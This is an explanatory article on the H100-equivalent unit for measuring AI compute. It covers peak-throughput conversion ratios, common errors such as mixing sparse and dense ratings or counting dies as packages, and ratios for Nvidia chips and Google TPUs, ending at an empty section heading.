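# H100-equivalents and other reference-chip units for AI compute

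## What an H100-equivalent is and where the unit came from

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI), equal to the capacity of one H100, a chip that Nvidia designed for training and running AI models. The H100 is the reference chip, and every other chip counts as a multiple or fraction of it. Analysts use the unit to express the capacity of a mixed collection of chips as one number, much as energy statisticians convert coal and gas into barrels of oil. Companies use it for single data centers and forecasters use it for the world's stock of AI chips, but they do not all define capacity the same way.

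A common unit is needed because companies use different mixes of chips. A large American company may run Nvidia's A100s, the H100s that followed them and TPUs (tensor processing units, which Google designs), while a Chinese company may run older Nvidia chips next to Huawei's Ascends. Simply counting chips treats them all as equal. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, estimates that about 58,800 A100s, 39,100 of Google's TPU v5e and 56,500 H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory) shipped in the first quarter of 2023. Together these make about 154,000 chips, but that total is a poor measure of how much computing they can do.

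The remedy is a weighted sum:

Fleet total in H100e = the sum, over all chip models, of (number of chips × conversion ratio)

Conversion ratio = the chip's score ÷ the H100's score

Epoch AI's figures imply that an A100 counts as 0.315 H100e, a TPU v5e as 0.199, and an H100 or H200 as 1. At those ratios, the quarter's A100s contribute 18,500 H100e, the TPUs 7,800, and the H100s and H200s 56,500, for a total of roughly 82,800. The TPUs make up a quarter of the chips but less than a tenth of the capacity.

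Conversion methods differ only in which score they use. Counting the chips introduces a separate error. Epoch AI's estimate for the A100s in that quarter ranges from about 45,300 to 76,500, and this uncertainty carries over into the H100e total however accurate the conversion ratio is.

### What the chips do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large matrices, or grids of numbers. Each entry in the result is a separate sum of products, so a chip can calculate thousands of entries at once. Accelerators are much more effective at AI work than ordinary processors (CPUs) because of this parallelism, according to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

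Which chips qualify is partly a choice. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) catalogued about 500 large systems. When a chip was missing from their reference list, Pilz and colleagues looked for circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, fast memory, support for the short number formats that AI uses, and evidence that someone had trained a notable model on it. Dean sets a numerical floor just below the A100, roughly a quarter of the H100's efficiency. Chips below the floor don't count toward the total, so two world totals in H100e can differ because they include different chips, even if they use the same conversion method.

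The usual measure of an accelerator's speed is its peak throughput in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or one multiplication. For whole numbers, the abbreviation is OP/s. A teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The peak can be calculated from the chip's design without running a workload. The H100 has 528 matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Each can perform 1,024 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the chip runs at about 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these figures gives 989 TFLOP/s. Real workloads fall well short of this because the units spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilization, which Dean assumes to be 40%.

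Throughput also depends on the number format, which sets the type of each number and how many bits the chip uses to store it. BF16 and FP16 take 16 bits, FP8 and INT8 take 8, and FP4 takes 4. Shorter formats lose detail but take less room, which Pilz and colleagues compare to writing a sum of money as "$15 billion" instead of spelling it out to the cent. Developers trained models mostly in 32-bit formats until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade, and by 2025 seemed to be moving to 8. Halving the number of bits usually doubles peak throughput, so a FLOP/s figure is hard to interpret unless the format is given.

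Nvidia's published ratings can differ by another factor of two, depending on whether they are sparse or dense. If two of every four values in a matrix are zero, the H100 can skip them, and the sparse rating counts the skipped operations as though the chip had done them. The dense rating counts only operations that the chip performs. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists the sparse ratings, 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8. The dense rating for FP8 is also 1,979, so it is easy to confuse with the sparse rating for BF16.

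Mixing up these ratings can change a conversion by a factor of four. In *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*, Byrne reported that Tesla planned 100 exaflops of computing on its own chips, and equated this with more than 25,000 H100s. An exaflop is a million TFLOP/s, so this comparison rates each H100 at about 4,000 TFLOP/s, which is its sparse FP8 rating. If Tesla's exaflops were dense 16-bit ones, using the H100's dense 16-bit rating would give about 101,000 H100s.

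Memory bandwidth is the rate, in bytes per second, at which a chip can move numbers from its main memory to its arithmetic units. It generally matters less for training, the process that sets a model's parameters, than for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Training handles large batches of data at once, so each number fetched from memory is used in many operations. In inference, a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the parameters again for every token. A model with 70 billion parameters in an 8-bit format fills 70 GB. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read that much and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token. Operators can reduce this imbalance by serving many users in one batch, but bandwidth often remains the limit. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend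 FLOP/s for judging training capacity and bandwidth for judging inference. Their example is the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On certain workloads, it runs models about as well as the H100 with a seventh of the FLOP/s.

Large models also run across many chips, which must constantly exchange results over chip-to-chip links and networks. Meta (2024), describing two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, reported that communication between chips in its small clusters reached more than 90% of the expected bandwidth. In a large cluster, it varied between 10% and 90% until engineers changed how the system scheduled jobs and routed traffic. Those changes would not have affected a rating based on peak throughput.

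Nvidia sells the H100 in more than one version. Analysts who specify which version they use as the unit generally choose the SXM, which sits in dense multi-chip servers. The PCIe card has about three quarters of the SXM's throughput and a memory bandwidth of 2 TB/s, so it counts as less than one H100e.

| H100 SXM | Specification |
|---|---|
| Peak throughput, dense BF16 or FP16 | 989 TFLOP/s |
| Peak throughput, dense FP8 | 1,979 TFLOP/s |
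| Memory | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W |

### From chip counts to a common unit

Before H100e became common, writers mostly listed chips or added up raw operations. In June 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis put Tesla's in-house equipment at about 4,000 V100s (the generation before the A100) and 16,000 A100s. It compared Tesla with Microsoft and Meta, which it said had more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes), but it didn't break that figure down by model. AI Impacts, a research group, added up operations instead, and estimated the combined capacity of the world's GPUs at 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s in a 32-bit format, with bounds of 1.4 and 7.7 × 10^21. While the A100 was the leading chip, some counts used it as the unit, including Tesla's 2023 forecast of its own capacity.

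Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a prominent early use of the H100 as a unit in January 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs* reproduces the Instagram post in which he promised 350,000 H100s by the end of the year and "almost 600,000 H100s equivalents of compute if you include other GPUs". Fortune (2024) interpreted the numbers as a message to researchers, who might join a company for access to scarce chips. Zuckerberg repeated the figure on an earnings call quoted by Air Street Press, and Meta repeated it in March.

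None of these statements gives a conversion ratio, and the number of chips depends heavily on it. About 250,000 of the 600,000 H100e had to come from chips other than H100s, which could mean 250,000 H200s at a ratio of 1, or nearly 800,000 A100s at Epoch AI's ratio of 0.315.

Tesla's use of the unit has been looser still. On an earnings call in April 2024, its chief executive, Elon Musk, spoke of roughly 35,000 active H100s, while the accompanying slides called them "H100 equivalent GPUs". Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the number might include other chips. That July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk reveals photos of Dojo D1 Supercomputer cluster*, Musk rated a planned installation of Tesla's own Dojo chips at 8,000 H100s. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) still uses the unit, listing the company's Texas clusters, Cortex 1 and Cortex 2, at more than 100,000 and more than 130,000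 H100e, but gives no conversion method. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists the same clusters in megawatts, at more than 90 and more than 115. All four figures are lower bounds, but dividing the megawatts by the H100e count gives around 900 watts per H100e for each cluster.

Musk's AI company, xAI, has made the largest claims. In July 2025 Musk posted that its goal was "50 million in units of H100 equivalent-AI compute" within five years. Tom's Hardware, which quotes the post, notes that the number of physical chips might be much smaller. xAI (2026) then announced that it had ended 2025 with over one million H100 equivalents, again without giving a method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using only 615,000 H100e in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 551,000 to 700,000. xAI may have used a more generous ratio for newer chips, or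 included installed hardware that Epoch AI did not count as in use, but there is no way to tell without xAI's method.

Analysts have been much more open about their conversions than companies. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) scored chips by their peak 16-bit throughput. Counting the chips was harder. For Nvidia, Epoch AI took $111 billion of data center revenue over ten quarters, subtracted networking equipment to leave about $90 billion, and divided by estimated chip prices. This gave roughly three million H100-equivalents from the start of 2022 to mid-2024, which Epoch AI divided among buyers by their share of Nvidia's revenue. Google does not report how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimated the number partly from power use. Google's TPU data centers reportedly drew over 1 gigawatt, which would equal about 650,000 H100s if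 the whole fleet were as efficient as the TPU v4.

In April 2025, Dean instead based the unit on total processing performance, a US export-control measure that multiplies operations by bit width. By this measure, the forecast puts the world's stock at 10 million H100e in early 2025 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

The most extensive use of the unit is now in Epoch AI's public databases, which rate chips by peak 8-bit throughput, whereas the 2024 estimates used 16-bit. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced a world total of more than 15 million H100e. Press coverage also reported the figure in this unit, as in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By May the total had reached about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

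A companion database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, divides the stock among the companies that own it. The AI Chip Users explorer followed in September and covers the developers that run the chips, many of whom rent them. To estimate OpenAI's compute, Epoch AI starts from the company's disclosures of its electrical power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI assumes that each year's new megawatts went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, then converts those chips to H100e. OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year, but its estimated H100e grew faster, from 103,000 to 386,000 to 1.74 million, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

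### Why a chip serves as the unit

Analysts can report peak throughput directly in FLOP/s. Pilz and colleagues, for example, list xAI's Colossus system, with its 200,000 H100s and H200s, at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* justifies using a reference chip instead mainly because people find it much more intuitive than a total of operations per second. The H100 became the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

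The argument from intuition has some merit, because errors in operations per second are easy to miss. Fifteen million H100e is about 3 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second, and few readers would notice if someone dropped three zeros. At roughly 1,000 TFLOP/s per H100, Musk's target of 50 million H100e is 50 zettaFLOP/s. Tom's Hardware reported the 50 million correctly but headed its discussion "50 ExaFLOPS", which is a thousand times too little.

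A ratio between chips is also less sensitive to number format than a raw total. Epoch AI notes that peak operations per second usually rise as bit width falls, so moving from 16-bit to 8-bit figures doubles the raw total but leaves most ratios unchanged. However, this means a writer can give a figure in "H100e" and leave out the format, or even the kind of score, without readers noticing. Epoch AI calls its measure an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications, but considers operations per second the most useful single measure available.

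Other analysts use other scores, which are of three kinds. Peak-throughput methods divide a chip's specified operations per second by the H100's. Measured-performance methods compare the two chips' speeds on the same AI task. Price methods use each chip's purchase price or hourly rental price as a proxy for its performance.

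## Converting by peak throughput

Epoch AI's rule bases the conversion ratio on each chip's peak dense throughput in an 8-bit format, which can be FP8 or INT8:

Conversion ratio = peak dense 8-bit throughput ÷ 1,979 TFLOP/s

Nvidia's GB200 systems, for example, contain GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper. Each of these GPUs has a peak of 5,000 TFLOP/s, 2.53 times the H100's, so a thousand of them count as about 2,530 H100e.

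The division is simple, but choosing the right throughput rating takes some care, because the wrong one can easily double or halve the result. Nvidia's specification table has eight throughput ratings for the H100 SXM alone. For newer chips, the rating also depends on the system that houses them.

### Where a peak rate comes from

A chip's peak throughput is the product of three design figures:

Peak throughput = operations per cycle in each matrix unit × number of matrix units × cycles per second

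Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on the H100 doubles the first figure to 2,048 operations per cycle and leaves the others unchanged. This gives the 1,979 TFLOP/s in Epoch AI's rule.

The same formula gives the A100's ratio. The A100 has 432 matrix units that each perform 1,024 8-bit operations per cycle at 1.41 billion cycles per second, for a total of 624 trillion operations per second. The H100 has 1.22 times as many units, each unit does twice as much per cycle, and the clock is 1.30 times as fast, so the H100 is 3.17 times as fast overall. The A100 therefore counts as 0.315 H100e.

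Blackwell's gain in peak throughput over the H100 comes mostly from faster tensor cores. Blackwell Ultra, the chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems, has 640 tensor cores according to Nvidia, only 1.21 times as many as the H100. Its 8-bit peak is 2.53 times the H100's, so each core can do about 2.1 times as much work per second.

These calculations use a chip's maximum clock speed, but a chip under sustained load may have to slow down to stay within its power limit. For one standard supercomputing benchmark, Nvidia calculated the A100's peak from a speed the chip could sustain, 1.305 billion cycles per second, which lowers the peak by 7%. Datasheets use the maximum clock speed for the H100 too, so some of the overstatement cancels out in the ratio of the two chips' peaks.

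### Ratios for Nvidia's chips

The table gives dense peak rates for Nvidia's main data center chips, with ratios at 16 and 8 bits. The GB200 and GB300 rows are for one GPU, not the whole system.

| Chip | 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit (TFLOP/s or TOP/s) | FP4 (TFLOP/s) | Ratio at 16 bits | Ratio at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | None | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | None | 0.150 | 0.150 |
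| H100 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B200, standalone | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2.28 | 2.27 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

The A100's rates also appear in kipply's *H100 inferencing*, and Wccftech compares the 8-bit and 4-bit rates of Hopper, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra.

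The two ratio columns are almost identical, so using 16-bit rates throughout would give nearly the same total for an all-Nvidia fleet as Epoch AI's 8-bit rates.

Some chips with equal ratios differ considerably in memory or in the speed of their chip-to-chip links. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference for performance calculations, lists the H200 with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100. Both count as 1 because they have the same peak throughput. The H800, a version of the H100 for China, also counts as 1, although Nvidia slowed its chip-to-chip links to comply with US export rules.

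A chip can have a lower throughput ratio than the H100 SXM but higher memory bandwidth. The H100 NVL, a card that fits ordinary servers, reaches 1,671 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, so it counts as 0.84 H100e. Its memory bandwidth is 3.9 TB/s, higher than the H100 SXM's.

### Dense and sparse ratings

Dividing a sparse rating by a dense one makes the ratio twice as large as it should be. A GB200 GPU's sparse FP8 rating is 10,000 TFLOP/s, and dividing this by the H100's dense rating of 1,979 gives 5.05 H100e instead of 2.53. The opposite mistake, dividing the GB200 GPU's dense rating by the H100's sparse rating of 3,958, gives 1.26. If both ratings are sparse, the ratio is correct because the doubling cancels.

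The speedup from sparsity cancels out when comparing the sparse ratings of Nvidia chips that have the same speedup, but not when comparing the H100 with a chip that has no sparse mode. That chip has only a dense rating, and dividing it by the H100's sparse rating would halve the ratio. Using dense ratings for every chip avoids this.

The H100's dense throughput is half its sparse rating, according to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, but this ratio doesn't hold for every newer chip. Wccftech lists Blackwell Ultra's FP4 throughput as 15,000 TFLOP/s dense and 20,000 sparse, so halving the sparse figure would give 10,000, which is a third too low.

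### 16, 8 or 4 bits

Comparing chips in different formats can also introduce an error of about a factor of two. Nvidia's introduction to the Hopper architecture describes the H100's matrix units as up to six times faster than the A100's, chip to chip. That figure compares the H100 in FP8 with the A100 in a 16-bit format, and the H100 is 3.2 times as fast when both use the same number of bits. Converting with the larger multiple would count an A100 as about 0.16 H100e, half the usual value.

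FP4 is harder to handle because the H100 has no FP4 mode, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* notes, so there is no FP4 rate to divide by. The obvious substitute is the H100's FP8 rate, since an H100 can run a model with 4-bit numbers if it first converts them to a longer format. On that basis, a GB200 GPU counts as 5.05 H100e and a GB300 GPU as 7.58. At 8 bits both count as 2.53, so the GB300's 50% advantage appears only in FP4.

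The choice of number format affects comparisons between countries, because Blackwell chips make up much of recent American capacity. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether the calculation used FP8 or FP4 for Blackwell.

Epoch AI uses 8-bit throughput because it understands that 8-bit formats are widely used for inference, and for training at the major AI companies. FP4 may take time to become as common in training. Judging by the title of Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, a chip's fastest format can be available for years before most developers train with it. Counting Blackwell at its FP4 rate would credit it with speed that many workloads do not yet use.

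Inferring one format's rate from another's is also unsafe. When Nvidia announced the B300, the standalone version of Blackwell Ultra, it advertised 50% more dense FP4 throughput than the B200, but it left FP8 throughput unchanged. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* extended the FP4 gain to the other formats, marking the results with question marks, and arrived at 7,500 TFLOP/s for dense FP8. At that rate, a B300 would count as 3.79 H100e.

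### FP8 and INT8

The H100 has the same peak rate in FP8 and INT8, so an analyst can use either. The A100 supports INT8 but not FP8, so its ratio compares its INT8 rate with an H100 rate that applies to both formats. This is reasonable for an older chip, although a model that depends on FP8 would need some adjustment to run on it.

The GB300 has a much higher peak rating in FP8 than in INT8. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's copy of the specifications, lists 720 PFLOP/s (thousands of TFLOP/s) in FP8 and 23 POP/s in INT8 for a rack of 72 GPUs. That is 10,000 TFLOP/s and about 320 TOP/s per GPU. The FP8 rating is sparse. If the INT8 rating is too, each GPU's dense INT8 rate is about 160 TOP/s, or 0.08 H100e.

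The difference is a design choice, not a misprint. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Nvidia gave the chip up to 50% more FP4 throughput by reducing its INT8 throughput. Converting a whole fleet by INT8 rates would therefore count an A100 as 0.315 H100-equivalents, almost four times as many as a GB300.

Epoch AI's phrase "FP8 or INT8" leaves this choice open, but Epoch AI states in its methodology, when explaining how it converts Huawei's chips, that the dataset uses a chip's maximum rating in formats of 8 bits or more. This rule selects FP8 for the GB300 and INT8 for the A100, and it excludes FP4 for every chip.

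### Chips with no 8-bit mode

Some older chips support neither 8-bit format in their matrix units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the FP16 or BF16 rate for these chips, but its description does not specify whether to divide that rate by the H100's 8-bit or 16-bit rate. For example, Nvidia's V100 has a 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOP/s. It counts as 0.063 H100e when divided by the H100's 8-bit rate of 1,979 TFLOP/s, and 0.126 H100e when divided by its 16-bit rate of 989 TFLOP/s.

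The sales data suggest that the divisor stays at 1,979. They include the MI250X, an AMD chip with a peak of 383 trillion operations per second at both 8 and 16 bits. Epoch AI converts 30,367 of these chips into 5,877 H100e, a ratio of 0.194, which is 383 divided by 1,979.

This treatment makes sense if the unit measures a chip's ability to do 8-bit work. A chip without an 8-bit mode can store the same numbers in 16 bits and process them at its 16-bit rate, while the H100 can use its faster 8-bit rate. Dividing by 989 would instead compare the two chips when both have to use 16 bits. Either method is defensible, but anyone who uses both in one fleet total should disclose it.

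### Standalone chips and racks

Nvidia sells Blackwell GPUs on their own and in GB200 and GB300 systems, which pair them with Nvidia's Grace processors. Epoch AI reports that the GPUs in these systems are rated for 10% higher throughput than the standalone B200 and B300. Each GPU in a system counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, compared with 2.27 for a standalone one.

Sources sometimes list the GB200's rating under the name "B200". Tom's Hardware's comparison does this, giving the "B200" 5,000 TFLOP/s of dense FP8. Epoch AI's sales data also use the higher rating for their "B200" row, which gives a ratio of 2.53, because Epoch AI believes that most Blackwell GPUs go into the 72-GPU racks. That is sensible for a world total, but applying the same ratio to a company that bought standalone B200s would overstate its capacity by about a tenth.

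Epoch AI also groups the less powerful B100 with the B200, since Nvidia does not report their sales separately and the B100 probably sold in small numbers. Tom's Hardware lists the B100 at 3,500 TFLOP/s of dense FP8, or 1.77 H100e, so each B100 counted as a B200 adds 43% more to the total than it should.

### Packages, dies and superchips

An analyst with the right ratio can still get the wrong total by applying it to dies instead of packages. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished component that goes into a server. An H100 package contains one processor die. A Blackwell package contains two, joined to work as one GPU, and the 5,000 TFLOP/s rating covers both.

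In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a slide showing shipments of 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Epoch AI points out that small text on the slide described Blackwell as having two GPUs per chip. Huang was counting each Blackwell die as a GPU, so the 6 million Blackwell GPUs were 3 million packages.

At 2.53 H100e per package, those shipments come to about 7.6 million H100e. Adding the 4 million Hoppers gives 11.6 million. Treating all 6 million as packages would give 15.2 million for Blackwell and a total of 19.2 million, which is 65% too high. Counting dies also works, but the ratio then has to be 1.26 H100e per die.

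The NVL72 rack, the most common Blackwell system, is useful for checking a conversion. It contains 72 packages and 144 dies, and its capacity is about 182 H100e whether one counts packages or dies. "Superchip" is a less reliable unit because Nvidia uses the word for modules with either two or four GPUs. A two-GPU superchip is 5.05 H100e. OpenZeka describes the GB300 rack as a combination of 18 superchips, so each of those has four GPUs and is 10.1 H100e.

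### A worked fleet

Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's shipments in the second quarter of 2025 are a good example because they cover chips with a range of conversion ratios: the heavily restricted H20, other Hopper chips and two versions of Blackwell.

| Chip | Number | Ratio | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 227,800 | 1.00 | 227,800 |
| H20 | 153,100 | 0.150 | 22,900 |
| B200 | 436,000 | 2.53 | 1,101,600 |
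| B300 | 215,500 | 2.53 | 544,400 |
| Total | 1,032,400 | | 1,896,700 |

The average chip in this fleet counts as 1.84 H100e. The H20s make up 15% of the chips but about 1% of the capacity, while the Blackwell GPUs make up 63% of the chips and 87% of the capacity.

Converting to H100e reveals growth that a chip count would miss. In the next quarter, Nvidia shipped almost exactly the same number of these chips, about 1,032,100, but their capacity rose by 25% to 2.37 million H100e because Blackwell GPUs had replaced many of the H20s and Hoppers.

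Changing one convention at a time for the second-quarter fleet gives a sense of which ones matter most:

| Change | Total H100e | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone ratings for the Blackwell GPUs | 1.73 million | −9% |
| INT8 instead of FP8 for the B300 | 1.37 million | −28% |
| 16-bit rates for Blackwell, still divided by 1,979 | 1.07 million | −43% |
| Sparse FP8 rates for Blackwell | 3.54 million | +87% |
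| Blackwell dies counted as packages | 3.54 million | +87% |
| Dense FP4 rates for Blackwell | 4.09 million | +115% |

These errors can also multiply. A GB200 GPU's sparse FP4 rating is 20,000 TFLOP/s, which would make each package 10.1 H100e. Counting its two dies separately would raise this to 20.2, eight times the usual ratio.

The chip counts are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the B200s in this quarter is 373,000 to 509,000, roughly 15% either side of the central estimate. This uncertainty is larger than the difference between standalone and rack ratings, but much smaller than the mistakes that nearly double the total. Better shipment data would therefore not make up for those mistakes.

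Huang's figures offer a rough check on the counts. Epoch AI's revenue-based model puts shipments through October 2025 at 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwell packages. At the same ratios, that is 10.7 million H100e, compared with 11.6 million from Huang's figures. The model overcounts Hoppers and undercounts Blackwells relative to Huang, and because each Blackwell converts to more H100e, its total is about 8% lower.

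### Strengths and limits

The main advantage of this method is that it needs little information. Manufacturers publish peak rates for most major chips, so an outside analyst can convert a fleet without access to the hardware. Benchmarks require running the chips, which the companies with the largest fleets rarely let outsiders do. Peak rates also make it easy to check someone else's work. A reader who has the chip counts can replace the 8-bit rates with 16-bit ones and recalculate the total in a few minutes.

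The results can also be added together, because each chip has a fixed score. A company's capacity is the sum of its data centers' capacities, and a country's is the sum of its companies'. Measured speeds can't be added this way, because a job usually runs less than ten times as fast on 10,000 chips as on 1,000.

A chip's peak rate is also the same for every buyer, while its price is not. Epoch AI's methodology cites reports that put an H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, depending on the date, the buyer and possibly how much of the server the price included. The peak rate also doesn't depend on how well a company's engineers write software. Leaving out software quality is an advantage when estimating how much hardware a company has, but a serious omission when estimating how much work the company gets done.

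When Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train a model, it corrects the peak rate for utilization. Its H100e figures include no such correction, but low utilization does not necessarily distort the ratios. If every chip reached 40% of its peak, a GB200 GPU would still do 2.53 times as much as an H100. The distortion comes from differences in utilization:

Effective ratio = peak ratio × (the chip's utilization ÷ the H100's utilization)

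Suppose a company reaches 40% utilization on its H100s but only 30% on newly installed GB200s, whose software is less mature. Each GB200 GPU is then worth 1.9 H100s to that company, rather than the 2.53 implied by peak throughput. As its engineers improve the software, the effective ratio will rise, but the H100e figure will stay the same because it is based on peak throughput.

The bigger problem is inference, where memory and communication often limit speed. The method rates a B300 no higher than a B200, although the B300 has roughly 100 GB more memory and Epoch AI estimates that it costs about $43,000, compared with $37,000 for the B200. Some buyers evidently will pay for the extra memory and FP4 throughput. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s suggests. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one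 year*, measures this gap using Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit throughput grew 2.6-fold.

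## Google, Amazon and Chinese chips on the peak-throughput scale

Nvidia's main data center chips have almost the same conversion ratio at 8 bits as at 16, but other companies' chips are less consistent. Some are no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, some are faster only when the 8-bit numbers are integers, and several Chinese chips have published ratings that contradict each other. The 8-bit rule still gives each chip a ratio, but the analyst has to make more choices to apply it.

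These choices affect comparisons between companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs.

### Google's TPUs

Google publishes peak rates for the TPUs it rents to cloud customers. The table divides these rates by the H100's dense rates, using each chip's faster 8-bit format.

| TPU | BF16 (TFLOP/s) | INT8 (TOP/s) | FP8 (TFLOP/s) | Ratio at 16 bits | Ratio at 8 bits |
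|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 275 | 275 | Not listed | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| v5e | 197 | 393 | Not listed | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| v5p | 459 | 918 | 459 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| v6e (Trillium) | 918 | 1,836 | 918 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2,307 | Not listed | 4,614 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The v4 is the exception because it is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. Google Cloud's *TPU v4* gives a peak of 275 trillion operations per second for both BF16 and INT8. The H100's peak doubles at 8 bits, so the v4's ratio to it halves. A fleet of 100,000 v4s counts as 27,800 H100e at 16 bits and 13,900 at 8 bits. Google lists the benefits of the v4's 8-bit mode as smaller batches and faster responses in inference, which peak throughput doesn't measure.

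In BF16, a v4 has about 0.28 times the peak throughput of an H100. Google opened the v4 to customers in 2022, when 16-bit training was standard, so the 8-bit rule understates what these chips contributed at the time. It also makes older estimates hard to compare with newer ones. For example, You and Owen's 16-bit estimate equates a gigawatt of TPUs as efficient as the v4 to 650,000 H100s, but the figure would fall to about 325,000 at 8 bits.

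The v4i, an even slower chip that Google built only for inference, counts as just 0.07 H100e in the sales data from Epoch AI. That is close to the chip's BF16 rate of 137 TFLOP/s, as listed in JAX's *TPU Hardware Reference*, divided by the H100's 8-bit rate. (JAX is Google's software framework for programming accelerators.)

The v5p and v6e gain speed from INT8 but not from FP8, so their ratings depend on which 8-bit format is used. Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* lists 459 TFLOP/s for both BF16 and FP8, which gives 0.23 H100e, and has no INT8 rate. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online guide How To Scale Your Model, lists an INT8 rate of 918 TOP/s, which doubles the ratio to 0.46. Google Cloud splits the v6e's figures between two pages. *TPU v6e* has the INT8 rate, which gives 0.93 H100e, and *TPU7x (Ironwood)* has the FP8 rate, which gives 0.46.

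According to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*, the v7 is the first TPU whose matrix units support FP8. Earlier generations used INT8 for inference and BF16 for training. The older chips probably convert FP8 numbers to 16 bits before multiplying them, which would explain why Google lists the same rate for FP8 and 16-bit numbers.

Epoch AI's rule uses the INT8 rating for these chips because it is higher. This is reasonable for inference but more debatable for training. INT8 values are evenly spaced, whereas FP8 values are closer together near zero and further apart elsewhere, which suits the wide range of values that training produces. A developer who trains in FP8 on H100s but has to use BF16 on v6es gets 0.46 of an H100 from each v6e, compared with 0.93 if they use BF16 on both. Training with INT8 is possible in principle. In Vahdat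 and Lohmeyer's *Enabling next-generation AI workloads*, Google's launch announcement for the v5p, a Salesforce researcher looks forward to using the chip's INT8 support through a library for low-precision training.

The v7 has an FP8 rate but no listed INT8 rate, so under the 8-bit rule its FP8 rate is compared with the v6e's INT8 rate. That gives a 2.5-fold increase, from 1,836 to 4,614. Google compares the two chips using FP8 for both and reports a fivefold increase.

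A TPU's ratio is a poor guide to its memory. One v6e counts as two v5ps, but the v5p has three times as much memory and about 1.7 times the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that Google kept producing the v5p after the v6e reached full volume, partly because the extra memory may suit some workloads better.

Peak rates may also slightly understate TPUs' performance relative to H100s. H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their claimed peak, while TPUs get closer to 95% in normal use, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. If that holds for the v7, its effective ratio would be between 2.6 and 2.8 instead of 2.33.

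Google's documentation often counts TPU cores instead of chips, so TPU totals are easy to misread. In Google's terminology, a TensorCore is a complete processing core, much larger than Nvidia's similarly named unit. Each v4 chip has two, and Google names v4 systems after the number of cores, so a "v4-4096" contains 2,048 chips. Each v7 chip also has two, and JAX presents each core as a separate device. A full v7 pod of 9,216 chips is about 21,500 H100e, but counting its 18,432 devices as chips would give 43,000. JAX's hardware table also lists rates per core, so using its v7 figure of 2,300 TFLOP/s of FP8 as the rate for a whole chip would halve the estimate.

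### The eighth-generation TPUs

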